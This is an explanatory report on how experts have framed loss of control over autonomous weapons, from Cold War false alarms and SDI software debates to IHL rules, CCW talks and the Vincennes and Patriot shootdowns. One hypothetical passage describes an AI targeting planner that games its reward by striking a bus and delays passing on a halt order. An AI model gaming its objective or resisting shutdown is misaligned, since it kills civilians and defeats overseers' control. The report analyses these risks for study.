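# How military and legal experts have framed loss of control over autonomous systems

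## What loss of control can mean

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and engages targets without further action by a human operator once it has been activated. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles. Since the 1960s, officers, defence scientists, lawyers and diplomats have warned that people could lose control of automated weapons and the computers that support those weapons.

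Military and legal experts have feared different things about autonomous systems. An engineer may worry about a programming error, while a diplomat may object to letting any machine decide who dies, however well it is programmed. Each view is a framing, which is an account of what the danger is, what causes it and who should fix it. Different framings lead to different remedies, so the engineer will ask for more testing and the diplomat for a treaty.

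### Automation, autonomy and the loop

In ordinary engineering, an automated machine carries out a task by rules people have set in advance. Autonomy usually suggests more freedom, such as adapting to circumstances or choosing among goals. The boundary is hard to find in practice. In March 2016 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, gathered officials from 20 states and 14 individual experts to discuss autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC's report of the meeting, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the three speakers on definitions agreed that no clear line separates "automated" from "autonomous" weapons. One of them gave the technical reason that both kinds can run without human intervention after someone switches them on.

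The ICRC focused on the human role rather than the machine's sophistication. Its working definition covers any weapon that can find and attack targets without human intervention, whatever its maker calls it. Some participants thought this too broad because it includes weapons that states already regard as lawful. One said that states would need a narrower definition before they could agree on regulation. The breadth is useful for studying loss of control because it brings in older weapons, which have a track record that future weapons lack.

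Military writers often describe an attack as a loop of finding, identifying, deciding and firing. A human in the loop must approve each attack. A human on the loop can supervise the weapon and stop it, and a human out of the loop can do neither. The same weapon can allow more than one of these arrangements. The Israeli Harop, for example, can attack by remote control or by itself, and the ICRC noted that some remotely operated guns might need only a software upgrade to fire without approval. Even a human on the loop may not have time to stop an attack. When a participant at the 2016 meeting asked whether fast defensive weapons left enough time for human intervention, a speaker replied that the system in question operated only for limited periods, but did not say how long an operator would have to intervene during those periods.

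A landmine raises the question of control even without a computer. The soldier who lays it chooses the place, but a footstep sets it off, possibly years later. Many people would deny that a mine "selects" anything, yet nobody can call it back or keep it from going off under a child. International rules limit where and how long it can stay dangerous. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), mines that do not destroy or deactivate themselves must stay inside fenced, monitored and marked areas. Some sea mines fall between landmines and modern autonomous weapons. The American Mark 60 CAPTOR, now out of service, was tethered at the sea floor, compared what it detected with stored submarine signatures and launched a torpedo when it found a match. The crew that laid it could not communicate with it afterward.

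A ship's gun in automatic mode still has a crew nearby. On the American Phalanx, a radar detects an approaching missile, a computer estimates its path and a 20 mm gun opens fire. Navies accept automatic firing because a person aiming by hand would be too slow. By 2016 at least 30 states owned similar defensive weapons, some in service since the 1980s. Operators could often switch them off after a malfunction or a mistaken attack. A speaker told the ICRC meeting that Iron Dome, Israel's rocket-defence system, intercepted almost 90% of its targets but had sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft as threats.

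A loitering munition leaves its crew with less control. It circles over an area, searches for something that matches a stored description and dives into it. The Israeli Harpy attacks radars this way. Its operator knows the area, the time window and the type of target, but not necessarily which object it will strike. The ICRC observed that armed forces have kept many existing autonomous weapons under tight constraints, using them for defensive tasks, against objects instead of people, in simple surroundings and for short periods. A munition that searches a wide area for hours loosens several of these constraints.

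### Six senses of the phrase

"Loss of control" can mean at least six different failures. The labels below are specific to this report; armies and treaties do not use them as a set.

- Malfunction: the system does what nobody intended because of a fault, an error or an unforeseen situation.
- Seizure: someone without authority hacks, captures, disables or redirects the system.
- Nominal control: a human formally decides but lacks the time, information or confidence to do more than approve.
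- Delegated judgment: people leave to a machine a decision that law or morality reserves for humans, even if the machine works as designed.
- Runaway escalation: automated systems on opposing sides react to each other faster than leaders can intervene.
- Unintended goals: a capable system pursues aims its operators did not choose and may resist correction.

Different meanings of loss of control can overlap. Malfunction and unintended goals, for example, both produce behaviour that nobody wanted. But an operator who reaches the off switch can stop a faulty weapon, whereas a system with unintended goals may be highly competent at pursuing them and may work around the switch.

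### One bus, six explanations

Suppose an army launches a loitering munition over a valley where enemy rocket launchers are hidden. Its task is to search a square ten kilometres wide for two hours and attack vehicle-mounted launchers. After fifty minutes, it dives into a bus and kills the passengers. The wreckage would look much the same under each of the following explanations.

In the malfunction story, the software mistook irrigation pipes on the bus's roof for rockets. The developers had tested it on launchers in open desert but never on farm traffic. Blame falls on the developers and testers, and perhaps on the commander who sent the munition somewhere they had not tested it. They should test more widely, correct the software and keep the weapon out of such valleys until they have. The case illustrates a distinction made at the ICRC meeting between reliability, which is how often a machine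 works as intended, and predictability, which is whether people know how it will behave in a given setting. A munition might hit the right target in 99 of 100 desert trials and still be unpredictable among farmers.

Loss of control can also mean seizure, in which the software works but an enemy breaks into the data link and sends a false target. The intruder is to blame first, and whoever secured the link second. Encryption and better authentication are obvious remedies. Cutting the link is another, but then the operator can no longer call off an attack. Armies already face this choice. Speakers at the ICRC meeting named jammed communications as one reason for wanting autonomy.

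Control is nominal when a human approves a machine's actions but lacks the time or information to judge them. Suppose a munition sends an officer a request for approval, with a grainy image and a box reading "launcher, 94 per cent". The officer has eight seconds to decide, has already approved forty such requests that day, and approves this one. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, partly explains the decision. An inquiry might examine only the officer, but someone who holds the nominal-control framing would also examine the commanders who set the pace and the designers who chose what the screen displayed. The remedy would be more time, a second source of information and fewer requests per person, rather than adding a human to the loop, since one is already there.

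Loss of control can also mean delegating judgment to a weapon that works correctly. For example, a munition could correctly identify a rocket launcher being towed by a bus and strike it as its makers intended, without any person weighing the passengers' lives against the value of the launcher. A critic would blame the government that permitted such use, and better sensors would not resolve the complaint. The remedy is to prohibit such use or to require a certain quality of human involvement, which campaigners and many states call meaningful human control.

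Loss of control can also mean runaway escalation between two armies' automated systems. In one example, an enemy air-defence battery detected a drone and switched on its radar automatically. Software on the other side classified the radar signal as preparation for an attack, released every munition in the area and loosened its criteria for targets. The enemy's network responded the same way. This took less than a minute, and no general on either side had ordered an offensive. Each system may have followed its instructions. Responsibility lies with the governments that connected sensors to weapons without a pause in between. Neither government can fully fix the problem alone, because adding a delay on one side may give the other an advantage. They would need an understanding about what their automated forces may do.

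The last explanation, unintended goals, requires a much more capable machine than a munition that compares radar signals with a stored list. Suppose an AI planning system directed the munitions, and its training had rewarded it for the number of launchers recorded as destroyed. It had learned to raise that count, and it struck the bus because the strike would be recorded as another launcher. When headquarters ordered a halt, it delayed passing on the order because a halt would have stopped the count from rising. The developers who chose the reward bear much of the blame, along with the commanders who gave the system authority over weapons before anyone had established what goal it had learned. They would have to change the training, test for hidden goals, and keep a means of shutdown outside the system's reach, or not deploy it.

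### The rules of war that apply

A lawyer would examine the same wreck under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Much of the relevant text is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it, but many of its rules also bind states as customary law, which comes from what states do and accept as obligatory.

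The first rule is distinction, which requires the parties to a conflict to always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. According to an ICRC (2020) paper, this duty is absolute and does not depend on what is feasible. In case of doubt, attackers must treat a person as a civilian and presume that an object normally in civilian use, such as a house or a school, has not become a military target. The same presumption probably applies to a bus.

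Proportionality applies even when the target is genuine. An attack on the launcher behind the bus would be unlawful if the expected harm to civilians were excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule concerns what the attacker could expect beforehand, so the number of dead does not by itself determine whether the attack was lawful. The rule also gives no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, which is one reason lawyers doubt that anyone can turn it into code.

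Under the rules on precautions, the people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. That last duty is hard to apply to a munition fifty minutes into its flight, because if the link is down, nobody can discover that the vehicle it is targeting is a civilian bus.

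Two further provisions concern the weapon itself. Article 36 of the Protocol requires each state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine for itself whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers must predict what the weapon will do, mainly from tests, and in 2016 the ICRC noted that no standard methods existed for testing autonomous weapons. Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks with a weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. The ICRC's study of customary law treats this definition as binding in civil wars as well as wars between states.

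Under Article 51(4), a munition that could never tell a launcher from a bus would be unlawful nearly everywhere. If a munition can tell them apart in empty desert but not on a busy road, its legality depends on where the army means to use it. This is why one of the legal speakers at the ICRC meeting said that nobody can judge the legality of autonomous weapons in the abstract.

Only people and states can owe these duties. Lawyers disagree about whether it is enough for designers and the launching officer to exercise judgment beforehand, or whether the law requires somebody to do so closer to the strike. The concern about delegated judgment depends largely on that question. The rules have little bearing on runaway escalation, because they regulate how a party conducts an attack and do not address two automated forces provoking each other into one.

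### Where states argue about it

The main diplomatic forum for autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons likely to cause unnecessary suffering or to strike civilians indiscriminately. Its five protocols cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war, and states can add more. According to UNODA, states banned blinding lasers in 1995 before anyone had used them in war, a precedent that matters to people who want an early ban on autonomous weapons. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has discussed autonomous weapons under the convention since 2017. The CCW decides by consensus, which means that no state formally objects. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) explains that a state may join a consensus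 while disliking parts of the text, and credits the practice with keeping militarily significant states in the negotiations but also with making progress difficult. States negotiated the bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions outside the CCW. In November 2026, opposition from powers including the United States and Russia kept the convention's 128 parties from opening treaty negotiations, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The expert group instead received two more years to draft a text whose legal force remains undecided.

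### Talking past each other

People disagree about loss of control partly because they mean different things by it. Evan Field, a US Marine Corps captain and lawyer, surveyed the debate and concluded that supporters and opponents are "often actually debating different points". His paper *Debating in Hi-Def* (Field, 2019) lists the questions that come up whenever someone proposes a military use of autonomy. People ask what happens if we lose control, if someone hacks the system, if it malfunctions and kills civilians, or if it interacts with people and other systems in ways nobody planned. Hacking is a way of seizing control, and unplanned interaction comes close to runaway escalation. Yet losing control appears in the list as if it were a separate hazard, without a definition.

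Field also noticed that the strongest objections are to letting a machine pull the trigger. But he was arguing for one side. He considered the call for a ban misguided and existing law adequate, or at least adaptable, and he expected a closer look at the technology to allay many legal worries. A closer look might reassure someone who fears malfunction, but someone who objects to delegating judgment can understand the software perfectly and still object just as strongly.

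### How to judge a framing, and why people revise one

One test of a framing is whether accidents, trials and wars matched what its proponents said would go wrong. Another is whether institutions kept it in their rules after the initial alarm faded. A framing also has to produce a requirement that someone can check. An inspector can time whether an operator is able to stop a weapon within five seconds, but cannot verify that "humans remain responsible" until someone specifies what those humans must do.

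The results need not agree. Institutions sometimes keep a phrase because it is vague enough for everyone to accept. A warning about an event that has never happened, such as automated systems starting a war between nuclear powers, may be sound even if no past case confirms it.

Accidents are the most obvious reason people change their framing, since an inquiry can show that the failure lay somewhere nobody had looked. New technology can also change it, because a method for testing fixed software may not reveal much about software that learns. Bargaining is another cause. In a forum that needs consensus, a new wording may record only what the most reluctant government would tolerate. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described any deal in the latest round as likely to rest on a "low common denominator". Rivalry matters too, and Field warned that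 the whole legal conversation could become moot if adversaries pulled ahead. Commercial dependence is a newer cause. An armed force that rents its AI from a private company may find that the company has its own views on how soldiers should use it, which raises the question of who should have control.

Accidents and new technology can show that a framing was wrong about the danger. Bargaining, rivalry and a supplier's terms can change what officials say about a weapon without changing how dangerous it is.

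## Computers and accidental nuclear war, 1960–1990

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people could lose control of a machine simply by being slower than it. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common, reassuring belief that a machine can do only what someone has put into it and so must always remain open to correction. His main example was a program that played checkers.

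IBM's checkers program reviewed its past games and adjusted the weight it gave to different features of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat its programmer, who could in principle work out the reason for any move, though doing so might take much longer than the game. Wiener expected human understanding to lag in the same way wherever machines worked faster than people. An off switch is little use to an operator who learns too late that the machine should be stopped. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls because his body does not tell him what position he is in.

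Wiener argued that if nobody can correct a machine once it has started, its purpose has to be the one we really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". He applied this to nuclear war, thinking it likely that learning machines would one day help decide when to launch the weapons. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, which need a scoring system. If the score left out something the country cared about, the machine might sacrifice the nation to win on points. This is an early account of a machine pursuing an unintended goal without malfunctioning.

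Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program at IBM, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that, except for occasional malfunctions, only what people put into a machine comes out of it. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or are derived from them by rules the programmer specified. Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

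Samuel's objection was fair in one respect, because Wiener had also compared intelligent machines to clever slaves who end up running their masters' affairs, which suggests that the machines have a will. But the war-game argument doesn't depend on machines having a will. A machine that derived every move from its scoring rules, as Samuel described, could still sacrifice the country for points, and its operator would have no more time to stop it.

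On 5 October 1960, the American warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty after a radar at Thule, Greenland, detected the rising moon. The false alarm occurred because the people who wrote the system's specification had not considered the moon, not because a component had broken. The computer scientist Alan Borning described the incident in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987), a long study of such failures.

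### From the sensor to the officer

By the 1980s a Soviet intercontinental missile would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and a missile from a submarine near the coast would have arrived sooner. Satellites could pick up the heat of an intercontinental missile's engine seconds after launch, but computers had to process the signal, so officers would not have seen a result for some minutes. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain could detect the missile about halfway through its flight.

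The data went to the underground command post of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado. Computers there analysed it, and a communications computer passed the results to the Pentagon's command centre, Canadian headquarters in Ottawa, and the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles.

Officers had three levels of conference for deciding whether to believe a warning of attack. A Missile Display Conference was routine. A Threat Assessment Conference brought together the senior duty officers at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. A Missile Attack Conference would bring in the president, and Borning reported that nobody had ever called one. NORAD's procedures also required a different kind of sensor to confirm an attack, so a satellite warning needed support from radar.

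### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979 someone at NORAD loaded a test tape containing a simulated attack into a computer that was mistakenly connected to the live warning system. The resulting alert lasted six minutes. Officers convened a Threat Assessment Conference, and ten fighters took off from bases in the northern United States and Canada.

The next alarm began at 1:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when screens at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later showed more. The duty staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, and the screens cleared. Then the command's screens showed land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's showed missiles from submarines. The duty controller sent about 100 B-52 crews to start their engines. Missile crews went to a higher state of alert, and the Pacific Command's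 airborne command post took off from Hawaii.

The senior duty officers doubted the attack because NORAD itself saw nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the command posts were receiving different information. They conferred and cancelled the alert after three minutes and 12 seconds. NORAD left the equipment unchanged, hoping the error would recur. It did on 6 June, and bomber crews started their engines again.

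Engineers traced the fault to one chip in the communications computer. To test the lines, the computer constantly sent filler messages that had the same form as attack messages, with a zero in the space for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, random digits replaced the zeros. The designers had included none of the standard checks for corrupted messages, so the displays showed the digits as missile counts.

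Borning agreed with most reviewers that the United States had been nowhere near launching its missiles. He credited human judgment, the need for independent confirmation, and procedures that gave officers enough time to notice a computer going wrong. This is good evidence for keeping people in the process, but it comes from peacetime. Borning expected officers to be less ready to blame the computer during a crisis or a conventional war, when an attack would seem plausible.

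The practical changes mostly concerned equipment and management. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a May 1981 report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), blamed the system's problems on poor management and an attempt to adapt inadequate computers to the job. The Air Force had begun the upgrade in 1968 and still had not finished it. In 1985, GAO testified that the faulty chip cost 46 cents, while correcting it and providing test procedures and facilities cost over $16 million. Engineers had also added backup systems. But according to the summary of that testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, the system still used incompatible computers, and false events continued.

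The repairs dealt with the alarms as malfunctions but did less about runaway escalation, which Borning considered at least as serious. Soviet forces could have seen the bombers and command aircraft getting ready and raised their own alert, which American sensors would then have picked up. The Pentagon said that Soviet readiness had not noticeably changed in June 1980. An assistant secretary of defence said "I'm going to duck that question" when a reporter asked him about the danger of each side reacting to the other.

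Borning described an older case in which separate reports built up a false picture. One night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American commanders in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. The jets were swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had suffered a mechanical failure, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. At the time, NATO's plan called for a single massive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and one American general reportedly feared that the reports might trigger it.

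Borning could not find out whether Soviet computers had raised similar alarms, but at least one had. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported missiles launched from the United States, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. The episode became public only after the Cold War.

### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate once there is no doubt that it happened. Launching early became tempting as missiles grew accurate enough to threaten even hardened silos, because a country could fire its missiles before the attacker's warheads hit the silos. The typical error of American missiles fell from about 1,300 metres for the older Titan II to about 280 metres for the Minuteman III, and Soviet missiles improved similarly.

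Waiting for radar to confirm an attack left less time to respond. If confirmation came halfway through a 30-minute flight, officers and the president had less than 15 minutes to confer, decide and get the order to the crews. Soviet leaders had even less time once the United States put Pershing II missiles in Western Europe, because those could arrive within 12 minutes of launch.

American officials kept their intentions vague. A Strategic Air Command general testified that the country had to keep launch on warning as an option because an enemy could never be sure it would not be used. Bruce Blair, a former launch control officer, told Congress that the forces were "operationally geared" for it. The Soviet defence minister denied in 1983 that his country was adopting the policy.

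Richard Garwin, a physicist and defence consultant, proposed a limited form of launch on warning. About 50 Minuteman missiles would take off unarmed on satellite evidence alone, and would arm only if they received a coded signal in flight. The national leadership would decide only whether a massive attack was under way, and everything else would be settled in advance. Garwin calculated that random radio noise would almost never match the code. Borning accepted the arithmetic but called it misleading, because it covered one possible failure and ignored many others. The plan gave up confirmation by a second type of sensor, and it assumed that Soviet officers would wait without responding while 50 missiles flew towards them.

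Leaders who had a few minutes to answer one question, using data from one kind of sensor, would have had little more than nominal control. Codes were better suited to preventing people from seizing and using a weapon. By 1987 the United States had fitted locks to all its nuclear weapons except submarine-launched missiles, so that nobody could arm one without a code from a higher authority. The locks could not stop a president from using the right code in response to a false warning.

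Blair proposed withholding authority for any nuclear counterattack for 24 hours. The delay would give people time to think, provided the communications network survived long enough to carry the order.

Borning's deeper worry was that nobody could test the American and Soviet systems as a whole. Engineers test for situations they have imagined. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but not that the specification covers everything it should, such as radar echoes from the moon. Routine use uncovers such omissions in ordinary conditions, but the two systems had never operated while both sides were on high alert, and deliberately creating that situation to test them would have been reckless.

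### Could anyone trust missile defence software?

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which the press called Star Wars, aimed to shoot down missiles with weapons based in space and on the ground. Its software would have to detect an attack, track thousands of objects, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check whether each shot had worked.

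David Parnas, a software engineer who had advised the Pentagon for years, joined the Strategic Defense Initiative's computing panel and resigned in June 1985. The New York Times (1985) reported that he had helped develop software for the Navy's A-7 attack aircraft and had no general objection to weapons work. The eight essays he submitted with his resignation were published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

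Parnas began by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. In a bridge or an amplifier, a small change in the input normally causes a small change in the output, so an engineer can analyse the design and rule out surprises. Software has a vast number of separate states, and even a tiny difference in input may put it in one that nobody has examined. Programmers therefore rely on trial and error. Parnas described how the Navy flew programmers to ships by helicopter to correct code, and how debugging notes could still be found on the walls of computer trucks used in Vietnam.

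The first realistic test of the Strategic Defense Initiative's software would be a nuclear attack, which would be too short for anyone to repair the program and would leave little possibility of human intervention. Programmers would have to guess beforehand which decoys the enemy would use and which parts of the network it might already have destroyed.

Parnas did not expect new methods to solve SDI's software problems. The artificial intelligence of the time relied largely on rules of thumb taken from human experts. Developers added a rule whenever the program got a case wrong, and Parnas thought this made it even less predictable than ordinary code. Some of SDI's tasks also had no human experts to copy. The mathematical proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and nobody could write a specification for SDI reliable enough to prove a program correct against it.

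Parnas (1986) later argued in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* that Americans could not give up nuclear deterrence unless they could trust the system beforehand. The president's goal would therefore fail even if the software happened to contain no serious errors.

The panel that Parnas had left, the Eastport Study Group, reached the opposite conclusion. Its *Summer Study 1985* (1985) judged that engineers could develop the necessary hardware and software within several years, though it agreed with Parnas that software was the hardest part of the problem. The panel harshly criticized contractors who had designed the sensors and weapons first and expected to add the software cheaply afterwards. It wanted loosely connected groups of satellites, each able to act mostly on its own data. Engineers could then test a few groups and infer how the full system would perform.

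John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, defended the feasibility of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) on narrow grounds. In *Statement on SDI for RISKS* (1985), he said that no principle of computer science ruled out writing and debugging a program for any particular task. In a draft from the same summer, *Computing for SDI* (1985), he took no position on whether the radars or the weapons would work.

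McCarthy was right that no theorem ruled out the software, but Parnas had not relied on one. He had argued from the limits of what anyone could know about a program before its first use. The Eastport design was a better answer to that problem because its simple, separate groups would be easier to test, though still not against a realistic enemy.

The two sides also held the system to different standards. Parnas judged it by Reagan's promise to free the country from nuclear weapons. The Eastport panel expected the first version to stop enough warheads to make Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed, which a fairly unreliable system might do. In *Star Wars Software*, panel members Cohen and Seitz (1986) protested that setting national policy had not been their job. But how reliable a defence must be depends on how much the country intends to risk on it working.

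The panel held that people had to control strategic forces, but that a purely defensive system might need less human control than offensive missiles. None of the proposed space weapons could damage anything on the ground. The distinction between defensive and offensive systems is reasonable as long as the defensive system stays defensive and nobody mistakes its activity for preparation to attack. The panel also pointed out that better sensors might give leaders more time to decide.

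Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that the United States never built the system, so the dispute was never tested. By then, some of the critics were asking whether computers would malfunction in weapons as well as in the systems that warn of an attack. Gary Chapman, who ran the group Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, edited *Computers in Battle: Will They Work?* (1987) with David Bellin. Jacky's chapter in it examined the Strategic Computing Program, a separate Pentagon effort to apply artificial intelligence to weapons.

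### Johnson against the Secretary of Defense

Clifford Johnson, a Californian with a background in computing, asked the courts to decide whether the Constitution allowed launch on warning. A district court dismissed his complaint in July 1984, and his lawyer, Claudia Brisson, argued the appeal a year later in San Francisco. The transcript of the Ninth Circuit hearing, *Clifford Johnson, Plaintiff-Appellant v. Caspar Weinberger, Defendant-Appellee* (1985), sets out both sides' reasoning.

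Citing a Senate report on the false alarms, Brisson told the judges that officers had held 3,703 routine missile display conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, almost seven a day. She then made two constitutional arguments against launch on warning. Only Congress can declare war, and a launch on warning in peacetime would start a nuclear war before Congress could act. By adopting the policy, the president would also hand his discretion to a computer. She said Congress could cure the first defect by giving its approval, but not the second.

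John Penrose, for the government, argued that military policy belonged to the president and Congress, and that the judges had no workable standard for deciding the case. He said the issue was not whether launch on warning was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the 1857 ruling that denied citizenship to Black Americans. When he described a nuclear launch as limited in time, a judge replied that it would be "very limited in time for everyone". Not all of the judges' remarks favored Johnson. One judge suggested that the ability to respond quickly would deter an attack, and that every machine is fallible, including cars.

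The false alarms only partly supported Johnson's argument. They proved that the computers made mistakes, but both times officers had decided how to respond. His stronger argument was that a president with a few minutes to act on a computer's report might have discretion in name only.

In a later suit, Johnson alleged that the defence secretary was already operating a launch-on-warning capability. The district court dismissed the suit because it raised a political question, one that the constitution leaves to the elected branches. Johnson appealed again, leading to the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Clifford J. Johnson, Plaintiff-appellant, v. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger, Defendant-appellee* (1988). He argued that relying on error-prone computers threatened his life and property in violation of the Fifth Amendment, and that the policy usurped the war powers of Congress and the president.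 He also invoked environmental law and the United Nations Charter, but the judges declined to consider those points because his brief had not properly argued them.

The court upheld the dismissal on a different ground. It held that Johnson lacked standing, the personal stake a plaintiff must show before a federal court will hear a case. It found that the injury he feared was hypothetical and shared by everyone else in the country, and that his knowledge of computers made no difference. The judges therefore did not consider whether the case raised a political question, or rule on whether a president may leave a launch decision to a machine. Governments returned to that subject decades later, when they pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

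## Air defence accidents, 1988–2007

Air-defence crews worked under the same kind of time pressure as the president in Clifford Johnson's lawsuits. American crews with only minutes to identify an aircraft shot down an airliner in 1988 and two friendly jets in 2003. The inquiries led experts to shift their attention from faulty machines to the people formally in charge of them.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

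On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links a radar to computers and missiles and can track many aircraft at once. According to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, Navy leaders feared for weeks that investigators would blame Aegis, but leaked findings showed that the investigators instead blamed sailors who had misread its data.

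The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes a crew already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airport that military aircraft also used. The missiles hit it seven minutes later. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation, and his team used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct the attack second by second.

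The crew's first mistake was to identify the airliner as a fighter. Aircraft carry identification friend or foe (IFF) transponders, which answer a radio query with a code. The airliner only ever sent a civilian code. But the sailor checking identities had aimed his query at the airport and left it there for almost 90 seconds, because the equipment did not follow a moving aircraft automatically. A military aircraft on the ground probably answered, and he announced an F-14. The ship's main computer never recorded a military code for the flight. Another sailor checked the airline timetable but overlooked the flight's listing. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this oversight partly to the dark room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure.

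The second mistake concerned altitude. The tapes show the airliner climbing steadily to 13,500 feet. When it was about 15 nautical miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending, and by the end he was shouting. The captain's main adviser on air threats passed this on without checking the console in front of him, which showed the aircraft climbing. Captain Will Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats and relied on what his officers told him. The large shared screens could not display altitude in real time. Rogers had known about the aircraft for three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire, but General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry, put Rogers's real decision time at less than a minute.

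Navy medical experts suggested that the petty officer had experienced "scenario fulfillment", unconsciously distorting the data to fit his conviction that an F-14 was attacking. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft. The frigate's captain judged the aircraft no threat, partly because it was not on course to pass close to his ship and was sending out no radar signals. Some of his sailors took it for a pilgrim flight.

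The Vincennes crew trusted one another over a machine whose data were correct, so the incident is a poor example of people trusting a machine too much. Rogers turned the firing key himself, but he had little time and false information, so his control was closer to nominal than it might appear.

The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, since the crew would have treated any unidentified aircraft approaching from that airfield as hostile. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* noted that Crowe himself had first repeated the crew's version to the public, saying the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor.

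Fogarty recommended no discipline. He asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the identification query follow the aircraft. Crowe wanted displays that separated crucial information from the rest, but if he was right about what Rogers would have done, better displays alone would not have saved the passengers. Crowe also pointed out that Aegis had never been able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, so people still had to judge that.

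### Two Patriot shootings in Iraq

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, can run in semi-automatic mode, where an operator must authorize an attack before it fires, or in automatic mode, where it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. He considered Safeguard's logic unsuitable for the lower, busier airspace where Patriot operates, because the computer handled ambiguous cases badly.

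When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud missiles flew too fast for people to manage each step of an interception. Hawley heard reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army came out of the war confident in the system.

The first fatal error of the 2003 war came on the night of 22 March, when a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and it appeared to be heading straight for the battery. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), programmers had based the classification rules on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so the rules were broad enough to include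 a descending jet. The report also found that the Tornado's transponder probably had a power failure that its crew could not see. The battery could have queried a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the codes.

The soldiers had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. The British board thought that if the soldiers had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

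The board listed "autonomous" operation among the causes, by which it meant that the battery was working without direct voice and data links to its battalion headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had little idea what else was in the sky. The summary describes the crew launching the missile but does not specify the firing mode. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that a US Army briefing recommended both operating manually and avoiding autonomous batteries.

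American and British officials described the cause differently. The US Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) attributed the misidentification to the transponder and said the crew had followed the rules. The British board listed the rules as a contributory factor, along with training, classification criteria and air route planning.

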